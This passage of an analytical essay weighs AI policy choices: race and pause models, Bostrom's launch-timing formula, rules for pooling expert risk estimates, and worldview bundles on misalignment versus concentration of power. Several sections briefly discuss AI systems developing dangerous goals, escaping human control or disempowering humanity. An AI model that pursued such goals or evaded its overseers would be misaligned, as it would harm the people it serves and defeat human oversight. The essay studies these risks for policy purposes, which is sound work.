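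The combinations produce four situations. When the harm from losing control would be very high, both states pause without an agreement. When it would be low, and especially when the states are nearly level, both race even though they know the race may end in ruin. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear the other will cheat. In the fourth situation, a leader may find it rational to pause while a state that is behind sees a chance to take the lead and races. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited but growing as governments and the public become more worried.

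A simplified version with invented rules shows where a probability enters. Two equal states can both pause, in which case each is equally likely to win safely later. A state that races alone always wins, but with probability $q$ it loses control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs $C$. A joint pause is worth $1-W/2$ to each state, while cheating is worth $(1-q)-qC$, so neither state gains by cheating when

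$$q > \frac{W}{2(1+C)}.$$

If the winner takes everything and losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, the joint pause holds only when $q$ is above 25%. If losing control is ten times as bad, it holds above 4.5%. At the 15% used by Roussel and colleagues, $C$ must exceed about 2.3. At 5%, which they give as a typical median forecast for extinction, it must exceed 9. Halving the winner's advantage, $W$, halves the threshold for $q$, so a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence can help sustain the pause just as a higher estimate of the danger would.

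In the simplified game, racing remains the best reply to a rival who races, whatever $q$ is. A high estimate makes a joint pause possible, but each state also has to believe that the other will keep to it. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own p(doom) and see how the incentives change. Its title is right for anyone whose estimate is above the threshold. Below the threshold, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

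Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a more pessimistic result. Its model is a preemption game, in which each side has to decide when to act before the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a version of the same model with two thresholds for the value of the prize. Fear of the rival makes a player deploy once the prize passes the lower threshold, but deploying makes sense after accounting for ruin only above the higher one. Between the two is the suicide region, where players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

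Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment has a 10% chance of ruin. If ruin means losing 9 units, the prize must be worth more than 1 unit to justify the risk, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. If ruin means losing 18, the prize must be worth more than 2. But if fear of the rival triggers deployment once the prize reaches 0.5 in both cases, a side will deploy in a "suicide region" where the prize doesn't justify the risk. Doubling the loss triples the width of that region, from 0.5 units to 1.5. Tan found that the region widens as the loss from ruin grows. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the idea to Washington and Beijing, which it describes as knowing the technology is unsafe but fearing even more that the other side will get it first.

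Roussel and colleagues find that the race eventually stops as the potential catastrophe gets worse, while Tan finds that a worse catastrophe only makes the race more irrational. The results probably differ because restraint achieves different things in the two games. In Tan's game, a player who holds back while the rival deploys still suffers the shared ruin, so a worse catastrophe gives no extra reason to hold back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' game, two states that pause together avoid the risk. Tan's solutions are therefore to make developers liable for unsafe deployment or to share the winnings. He expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

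Real governments also choose more than once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models the race between the US and China as a series of strategic interactions. Repetition can support cooperation, because a state that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later. But if both states know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. An AI race may have such a last round if one breakthrough gives the winner permanent control.

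For a coordinated pause to work, the leader also needs enough time to respond if a follower cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) models that time as the leader's advantage, since a follower who cheats must first catch up. In every case it models where the leader starts with any time to respond, the leader has less two years later. The window is also shorter if the follower depends little on copying the leader. If the leader needs two months to detect cheating and two more to restart its own work, a six-month window is enough but a three-month window is not, so an agreement that is safe to sign this year may be unsafe to keep later. A government that puts the probability of misalignment at 30% has as much reason to care about this window as one that puts it at 3%, because a pause that collapses does little for either.

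### Whose lives count

The race models above largely leave out what people lose by waiting. Another forum calculation assumes that superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if the world delays it to 2100. It counts the extra deaths and suffering from the delay as a loss of 1% of a good future. Delay is then worth about 0.69 of a good future, compared with 0.50 for rushing. Delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success only from 50% to 51%, because the calculation places nearly all the value in the distant future.

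Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are alive now. They will all die without some medical breakthrough, and about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

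$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds whenever $x$ is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and $r$ the continuous rate at which the risk falls. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch as soon as the risk has dropped to

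$$P^{*} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

The table applies this formula to several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |

A person who puts the risk at 10% would launch immediately in every row except the last two, and would wait only about a month in the 20% row. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it need not be long if progress is very fast. Discounting the future favors caution, and a 3% yearly discount lowers the 32% in the table to 23%. The best date also depends on the person, because the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy.

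In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, although they were central to Bostrom's earlier writing. Bostrom says he is exploring only one perspective, but Haggstrom still worries that policymakers will take the result literally. Haggstrom adds that people want things besides longer, better lives, including a future for humanity, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

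Even a little concern for future people can justify a longer wait before launch. Under Bostrom's formula, with a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, as one reader supposed, they could wait about 22 years, which would cut the risk at launch to about 16%.

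Readers also complained that Bostrom gives too little weight to other ways to extend life, such as anti-ageing research without superintelligence. He accepts that such a breakthrough would justify a longer delay, perhaps decades, because people could then wait without dying. Another reader compared a 97% risk of extinction with killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the break-even point for life expectancy, not a level of risk he recommends.

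Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh economic growth against the risk of extinction after an AI takeover. In their model, a benevolent planner who decides for everyone may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk can't be cut to zero. The choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by $\theta$. When $\theta$ is above 1, as most estimates of individual behaviour suggest, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of wellbeing.

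Suppose people consume ten times what they need to survive and would stay at that level without AI. With $\theta$ = 2, their wellbeing is at 90% of its maximum, so they should accept at most a 10% risk of extinction in return for unlimited wealth. With $\theta$ = 1, wellbeing has no maximum, and a thousandfold rise in consumption would quadruple it, which would justify a risk of up to 75%. Ordinary growth without AI would lower both limits. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks may make the decision.

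These results conflict less than they seem to, because they count different benefits. Growiec and Prettner's planner gains money, which is worth less to people as they get richer. Bostrom's people gain centuries of life, which he values more highly, though some of his models count extra years for less. Two people who agree about AI, including a 20% chance of catastrophe, can therefore still disagree about a pause, and better forecasts would not settle their dispute.

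### Spending a lead on a late pause

Bostrom roughly sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use its help. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause starts when AGI arrives and lasts from a few months to a few years.

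Pausing at that point also lets developers change their minds. In one of Bostrom's models, they don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk passes each test 80% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, instead of fixing a date in advance.

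A developer that is ahead can pause alone, as long as it resumes before a rival catches up. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. But he notes that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

The 2024 race model gives a rough estimate of what a country gives up by using its lead to pause. The table uses the corrected version, in which the US is ahead by a year, give or take a year, and assumes that China doesn't slow down and that the risk from a Chinese-built system stays at 20%. The last column gives the level to which a pause must lower the risk from an American-built system, originally 10%, to be worthwhile.

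| Share of the lead spent | Chance that the US still wins | Risk must fall from 10% to |
|---|---|---|
| One-twelfth | 82% | 9.4% |
| A quarter | 77% | 8.0% |
| Half | 69% | 5.1% |
| All of it | 50% | Not possible |

If the uncertainty shrinks along with the lead, the same figures apply to a shorter lead, so a one-month pause out of a four-month lead has to cut the risk to 8% to be worthwhile. The value of a pause then depends heavily on when it happens. If safety work reduces risk by 10% a year, six months lowers it only from 10% to 9.5%, far too little to justify using half of a one-year lead. If researchers who have the finished system can halve the risk in a few months, using half of the lead roughly breaks even, and using a quarter is clearly worthwhile.

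OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. Each company acted alone, so it lost some of its lead over competitors in the United States as well as in China. The calls that year to pace development across the whole industry are different, because companies that slow down together keep their relative positions. A modest gain in safety can justify a short pause by one company acting alone, but a long pause requires either a large gain or a rival that also stops.

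### What a pause does to power

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Work may move to less careful developers or continue in secret. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which he thinks would deprive everyone alive of the chance of a much longer life.

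A pause's effect on concentration of power is the side effect that matters most for ranking the risks. A government moratorium with an exemption for national security would move the strongest AI into the military, where fewer people could see what it was doing. A worldwide ban would avoid that exemption but need a strong system of control, which Bostrom worries could push the world towards totalitarian rule. The table applies the break-even formula to hypothetical versions of these pauses, with concentration of power weighted half as heavily as a misalignment catastrophe.

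| Illustration | Cut in misalignment risk | Added concentration risk | Break-even probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National moratorium with a military exemption | 10% | 4 points | 20% |
| The same, if the work moves abroad | 0% | 4 points | None |
| Worldwide halt with limited inspections | 50% | 2 points | 2% |
| Worldwide halt with pervasive surveillance | 50% | 10 points | 10% |

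A person who puts the chance of misalignment at 5% should support the worldwide halt if inspectors only have to check large data centres, and oppose it if enforcement means watching everyone who owns a computer. Cheaper and better chips would make such widespread surveillance more likely, because developers could train dangerous models on ordinary machines. Someone who puts the chance at 30% should support the halt in either case, and should also accept the national moratorium unless it merely moved the work abroad.

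## How the method of combining estimates changes the ranking

A government that consults several experts gets several probabilities for each risk and has to combine them, because the break-even formula takes only one. The choice of rule for combining them hardly matters if the experts roughly agree, but estimates of misalignment are so far apart that the choice can determine which risk comes first.

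### Four rules and an invented panel

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The median is the middle probability when they are in order. The geometric mean of odds turns each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the odds of all $n$ people, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability:

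$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}.$$

Weighting by track record gives more influence to people whose past forecasts were more accurate. It can modify any of the other three rules.

Suppose five panelists put the probability of misalignment at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 80%, and of concentration of power at 8, 10, 12, 12 and 15%. The panelist who says 80% for misalignment says 12% for concentration of power. In the table's last row, this panelist has a poor record, so their estimates get a quarter of the weight of each other panelist's.

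| Rule | Misalignment | Concentration | Ranked first if equally bad | Misalignment ranks first if it is worse by a factor of more than | Running example's policy (break-even 7.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.6% | 11.4% | Misalignment | 0.5 | Adopt |
| Median | 5% | 12% | Concentration | 2.4 | Reject |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.2% | 11.2% | Concentration | 1.2 | Adopt |
| Mean weighted by record | 11.3% | 11.3% | Tie | 1.0 | Adopt |

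One panelist's 80% estimate causes most of the difference between the mean and the median. It accounts for 16 of the mean's 21.6 points, but the median would be the same if that estimate were 6%. The geometric mean is between the two because the two very low estimates reduce it. With the geometric mean, misalignment could also rank first if the 80% panelist's good record justified giving them about 1.3 times the weight of each other panelist.

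The policy a method favours can also differ from the one its ranking would imply. The geometric mean ranks concentration first but still favours the policy in the running example, which treats a misalignment catastrophe as twice as bad as a concentration catastrophe. With that severity ratio, only the median still ranks concentration first.

### One survey, two verdicts

The same problem arises with real answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for which Kestin and Soares give a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If both figures are read as probabilities of misalignment, the running example's policy loses 0.5 weighted points at the median and gains 1.7 at the mean. In the 2024 round, that policy gains at both the median of 10% and the mean of 18.3%. But those figures lie on either side of the 15% break-even for the invented national project, so the choice between them changes the result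 for that project instead.

Following the median resembles a majority vote. In the invented panel, three of the five would reject the policy, expecting it to lose between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The other two expect gains of 2.5 and 14.5 points. The average of the five expectations is a gain of 2.8 points, which equals the policy's value at the mean probability. The two values always match when a policy's benefit rises in a straight line with the probability, as it does in the break-even formula.

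A single survey answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, so an analyst has to replace that answer with a small positive number. If a sixth panelist answered 0%, replacing it with 1% would give a pooled misalignment estimate of 6.5%, and replacing it with 0.01% would give 3.1%. The arithmetic mean would be about 18% in both cases.

The choice of summary also affects published rankings. Saeri and colleagues ranked their 24 risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. "Competitive dynamics", meaning unsafe AI released because of a race, tied for first place with "dangerous capabilities" at 3.49. But its average chance of a catastrophic outcome was 16.6%, lower than that of weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and power centralization (18.0%), which both ranked below it on severity. They describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small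 changes to the severity scale could move some risks across their 10% reference level.

### The argument for the mean

The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the mean is the better quick rule. If several people use different models of the world, and one of the models is roughly right but nobody knows which, the probability of the event is the average of their probabilities. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a risk is 1% or 50%, the overall risk is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%.

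The method of combining estimates can reverse a decision about a large loss or gain. One forum reader compared an option worth 10 for certain with a gamble that pays 500 if an event happens. Two experts put the probability of the event at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 at the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, which makes it the better choice, but only 5 at the geometric mean of 1%, which makes it the worse one. If the sceptical expert had said one in a billion, the gamble would be the worse choice at the geometric mean even for a prize a thousand times larger. The reader found it absurd to reject the gamble in that case, when the other expert still gave the event a 10% chance.

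The mean also keeps totals consistent, which matters when comparing several risks. Suppose one expert puts misalignment at 1% and misuse at 19%, and another reverses the two numbers. If the two catastrophes can't both happen, both experts put the total at 20%. The means are 10% each and add up to 20%. The geometric means of the odds give 4.6% each, which adds up to only 9.3%. That is less than half the total both experts gave, and the gap arises only because they disagree about the source of the risk. Medians can also give the wrong total. If three experts agree that exactly one of three events will happen, and each gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others, the three medians add up to 75%.

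If an analyst rescaled the geometric means to add up to the total, the estimate for misalignment would depend on whether anyone had also asked about misuse.

When a decision depends on what happens over 25 years, each person's yearly estimate should be converted to a 25-year risk before averaging. If two people put a yearly risk at 10% and 0.1%, their 25-year risks are 93% and 2.5%, which average 48%. Averaging the yearly estimates first gives about 5% a year, which compounds to 73% over 25 years.

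### The argument for the geometric mean

The mean barely changes when a low estimate is replaced by an extremely low one. A forum post in favour of the geometric mean gives the example of an outsider who puts an event at 10% and an insider with privileged information who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The geometric mean falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. If the insider's extreme number reflects strong evidence, taking the mean discards most of that evidence.

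But an extreme number need not reflect strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a particular sequence of 20 coin flips, to which one person assigns about one chance in a million and another assigns 10%. Here the person who says 10% is the one claiming special knowledge. Critics of the mean respond that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the mean is 1 in 100, which would make lottery tickets a very good investment. A reader replied that the tenth person might be the only one who checked. If the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, nine people might calculate tiny odds from the length of the sequence while the tenth finds it in a database of common viruses. No pooling rule can distinguish the two cases, because the numbers are the same. The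 80% panelist in the invented panel could be like the tenth person in either example.

The geometric mean of odds has another advantage: it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two people put a risk at 10% and 1%, and then a warning sign appears that both consider ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Their estimates rise to 53% and 9%. The geometric mean gives 25% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 37% if the analyst pools first and 31% if the analyst updates first.

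Defenders of averaging reply that the warning sign should change how much the analyst trusts each person, as well as each person's estimate. The person who said 10% had given the sign a higher probability, by a ratio of 1.9 to 1.09. Weighting the two people in that ratio raises the second answer to 37%, which removes the inconsistency.

#### What the scored forecasts show

Tests on ordinary forecasts favour the geometric mean. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that it predicted better than the mean and the median when combining forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. A forum user then compared the rules on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, using the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. The mean scored 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the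 mean's score to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean.

Part of the geometric mean's success may come from pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which helps when forecasters are too cautious. When another user pushed both rules towards the extremes by the amount that worked best for each, their Brier scores were identical. The geometric mean kept a small advantage only on a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Raising the invented panel's pooled odds to the power of 1.5 would push its geometric means towards the extremes in the same way. Concentration would stay ahead of misalignment, but the estimate for misalignment would fall from 9.2% to 3.1%, and the panel would then reject the running example's policy.

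A simulation posted in reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests when the geometric mean should do better. All its experts follow the same stream of news, but each stops at a random point that nobody else knows. Experts with more extreme estimates have, on average, followed the news for longer, so they should get more weight, as they do under the geometric mean. Both rules fail if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose a risk starts at 10% and two people find independent evidence that raises it to 25% for each of them. Together their evidence implies 50%, which no average of their estimates can reach.

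Disagreement about AI risk probably comes more from different models of the world than from how closely people have followed the news. Participants' beliefs hardly converged after months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to the machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki. That supports using the mean for policy choices, but the mean depends heavily on the highest estimate.

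### How one calculation turned 17% into 1.6%

A calculation posted on an online forum in 2022 shows how much these choices can change the result from a single set of answers. Its author asked 42 people from communities concerned with AI risk for the probability of each step in a chain like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. To represent the group's uncertainty, the author picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The author concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%.

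Critics objected that people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. One critic imagined a person who gives 10% to each of six steps and another who gives 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Picking each step's estimate at random from one person or the other gives an average total of only 2.6%, because almost every chain then includes some of the pessimist's answers. This procedure treats each person as right about a random half of the steps.

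The author tested the objection by keeping each person's answers together, which gives four versions of the result.

| How the analyst builds the totals | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different people mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing people's answers cuts the estimate by a factor of less than two. Replacing the mean with the geometric mean cuts it by a factor of six to eight, and only this change moves the estimate across the running example's break-even of 7.5%. Another critic therefore argued that 9.6% was the fairer headline figure, because someone betting on the outcome should average over the worlds that might exist. The author thought either mean was defensible and cared more about the spread of results. That spread is a good reason to find out which kind of world this is, but until someone does, a policy's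 expected benefit depends on the average risk.

### Who is on the panel

A combined estimate depends on who answers as well as on the pooling rule. Before their Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% agreed. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters (2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement. The surveys took place at different times, but most of the gap is probably due to who took part. The audience's median and mean estimates of the risk were both about 50%, so switching between the two would not have corrected for this.

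Weighting the estimates by claimed expertise would not have helped much either, because before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave estimates similar to those of people who knew little about it.

The choice of combining rule also affects how much selection bias distorts the result. Suppose a tenth of the respondents to the 2023 researcher survey had been people like the Harvard audience. The mean would have risen from 16.2% to 19.6%, while the median would probably have moved much less.

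People who don't reply to a survey can matter even more. Only about 10% of those invited answered the 2024 survey of AI researchers. If the rest would have averaged 5%, an illustrative guess, the mean for everyone invited would be 6.3%, compared with 18.3% for those who replied. The policy in the running example would then fail even under the rule most favourable to it.

### Whether good forecasters deserve more weight

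Estimates can be weighted by track record if some forecasters have proved more reliable than others. The 2022 tournament allowed a test of this because it also included short-run questions that could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from renewable energy and nuclear weapons to AI progress. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. On that evidence, the two groups should get equal weight.

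On the AI questions alone, however, superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. The Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* confirms that both groups underestimated progress on three tests of AI ability: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

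Suppose someone gives the experts 2.5 times the weight of the superforecasters for this reason. The Longterm Wiki lists median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Their equally weighted average is 1.7%, and the new weights raise it to 2.3%. That would change the decision only for a policy whose break-even probability lies between those two averages. Ignoring the superforecasters would raise the estimate to 3%, still far below 7.5%.

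The weights could reasonably be more extreme. Four independent AI questions in a forecaster's record, each favouring the experts by a factor of 2.5, would give a combined factor of about 40. But AI advances tend to arrive together, so four surprises may reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress, and the right factor may be close to 2.5.

Forecasting test scores well is also only part of estimating extinction risk, because someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether people will control it. The underestimates therefore most clearly support putting more weight on rapid progress, which can matter more than reweighting the forecasters. In the earlier illustration with the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, raising the chance of rapid progress doubled the estimate for 2100 and moved it past the running example's break-even.

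Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The institute also intends to identify the panelists who were most accurate about AI and examine their views on other topics. Accuracy would be a better basis for weighting forecasts than group membership, because opinions vary widely within each group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the institute found the single best forecaster.

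Track records help much less in ranking misalignment against concentration of power. The institute's list of subjects for the resolved questions includes no coups or lasting dictatorships, so a forecaster who predicted AI test scores well has shown no particular skill at judging political danger. Using one set of weights for both risks would assume that the skill carries over. Using separate weights would combine different people's views of the two risks, as the 2022 calculation did with its steps, and could lose the connection between each person's two estimates. For example, someone who expects AI systems to escape control may think a takeover by humans is unlikely for that reason.

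## Changing one number at a time or a whole worldview

Analysts often test a result by changing one input at a time while holding the others fixed. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (2017) describes this as the traditional approach to sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its result. The approach works well when the inputs are independent, but estimates about AI risk are usually connected, because a view about how hard alignment is, or how fast AI will improve, affects several inputs at once. Changing only one number can then produce a combination that nobody believes.

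### The running example, varied both ways

Suppose someone starts from a 10% probability of misalignment. The table shows the running example with its inputs changed one at a time, then together. All the numbers are illustrative, and concentration of power still counts half as much as a misalignment catastrophe.

| Version | Probability of misalignment ($p$) | Cut in that risk ($a$) | Added concentration risk ($b$) | Gain, as a share of the future's value |
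|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 3 points | +0.5% |
| Only $p$ raised | 40% | 20% | 3 points | +6.5% |
| Only $p$ lowered | 3% | 20% | 3 points | −0.9% |
| Only $a$ lowered | 10% | 5% | 3 points | −1.0% |
| Only $a$ raised | 10% | 50% | 3 points | +3.5% |
| Only $b$ raised | 10% | 20% | 6 points | −1.0% |
| Only $b$ lowered | 10% | 20% | 0.5 points | +1.75% |
| Hard and fast | 40% | 5% | 6 points | −1.0% |
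| Easy and slow | 3% | 50% | 0.5 points | +1.25% |

Raising $p$ alone to 40% makes the policy look excellent. But a person's reasons for putting misalignment at 40% also affect the other inputs. If alignment is very hard, a modest safety policy solves less of the problem, so $a$ is lower. If AI improves very fast, a small lead quickly becomes a large one, and whoever controls the leading project gains more power, so $b$ is higher. When all three inputs change to fit this "hard and fast" view, the policy does harm.

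The policy does harm when only $p$ falls to 3%, but it does good under the "easy and slow" bundle. A person who puts misalignment at 3% may think most of the remaining danger comes from carelessness, which extra effort can largely remove. Slow progress also gives rivals time to catch up with any leader.

Each bundle has its own break-even probability, 60% for the first and 0.5% for the second, so the original 7.5% applies to neither. Someone who is unsure which bundle is right should adopt the policy only if she gives "hard and fast" less than about a 56% chance, which corresponds to an overall probability of misalignment of about 24%. She should therefore adopt the policy below 24% and reject it above, the opposite of the rule in the original example.

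Changing several inputs together does not always overturn a result. In the 2024 race model, for example, racing stayed ahead when all the risks rose in proportion.

The reason for a high estimate also matters. If someone puts misalignment at 40% because she thinks companies are reckless, rather than because she thinks alignment is hard, a policy that makes companies careful might halve the risk. With $a$ at 50% and $b$ at 6 points, the gain would be 17%.

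### Three doctrines about the future of AI

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three bundles.

| Doctrine | Pace of progress | Who ends up in control | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence possibly within a few years | The first group to build it | One state or group gains power over everyone else |
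| Extinction | Much the same | AI systems | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Replacement | Usually slower | People, in roughly today's states and economies | Unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation |

Supporters of the first two doctrines largely agree about the speed of AI progress. Both expect AI to take over much of AI research, and supporters of the dominance doctrine conclude that even a small lead could then become impossible to close. The two groups disagree about whether the people who build a superintelligence could control it.

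That disagreement affects the "hard and fast" bundle, which assumes that a policy adds 6 points of concentration risk. A supporter of the extinction doctrine might accept the 40% and the 5% but expect anyone trying to seize power to lose control of their own AI systems. If the policy therefore adds only 1 point, it gains 1.5% instead of losing 1%. It is a net loss only if it adds more than 4 points. So two people can agree that alignment is hard and progress is fast, yet disagree about what follows for concentration of power.

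### Matching a strategy to a worldview

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), a study for the research group Convergence Analysis, compares three strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. Under cooperative development, several developers build defences before dangerous systems spread, without a race for dominance. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build aligned advanced AI first. The third strategy is a global moratorium.

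Their difficulty scale runs from 1, where today's training methods are enough, to 10, where alignment needs entirely new approaches or is impossible. They favour cooperation when alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time, and strategic advantage when time is somewhat short and alignment is not extremely hard. If alignment is very hard, they think only a moratorium is viable, unless transformative AI is a long way off.

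Their comparison shows which plan suits each worldview, but not which plan suits someone who is unsure which worldview is right. A critic objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because a misalignment catastrophe is so much worse than an unnecessary delay. The reply was that the recommendations assume certainty about each scenario, and that uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium.

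Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation achieves 95% of a good future's value if alignment is easy and 30% if it is hard, while a working moratorium achieves 85% and 70%. The moratorium has the higher expected value once the chance of hard alignment passes 20%. Someone who puts that chance at 25% should support a moratorium, even though she thinks alignment is probably easy, in which case cooperation would be better.

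The reply also warned that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome, because careful developers would lose their lead and the chance to build defences. Suppose a moratorium fails half the time, and failure leaves 70% of the value when alignment is easy and 20% when it is hard. The required chance then rises from 20% to about 54%.

Other assumptions can accompany these two. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, expect AI to surpass the smartest humans, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s, and consider loss of control the default outcome. They also think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. That third belief weakens the case for cooperative development, which depends on building defences in time, even for someone who disagrees with them about alignment.

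### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

Forecasters who disagree about AI risk sometimes agree about how soon powerful AI will come. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project from spring 2023 that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. But both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned participants.

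The concerned participants and the sceptics differed more about what would happen afterwards. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Their probabilities for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected broader assumptions: the sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the history of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving others extinct.

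These forecasts give $p$ for two worldviews but not $a$ or $b$. If both groups thought the running example's policy would cut misalignment risk by a fifth, a concerned participant who puts that risk at 20% should accept up to 8 points of added concentration risk, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% should accept less than 0.05 points. The two could still agree, because a sceptic who thinks society changes slowly may also expect the policy to concentrate power very little. Catastrophe in the forecast means extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which is narrower than in the running example because it excludes a permanent loss of control that left most people alive.

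### What bundles hide

Few people hold a pure version of any worldview. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across the three doctrines, and Amodei, one of their sources, is an example. They cite him on the lasting advantage a leading country might gain, which fits the dominance doctrine, and treat one of his essays as an expression of the replacement doctrine. They also quote his estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation.

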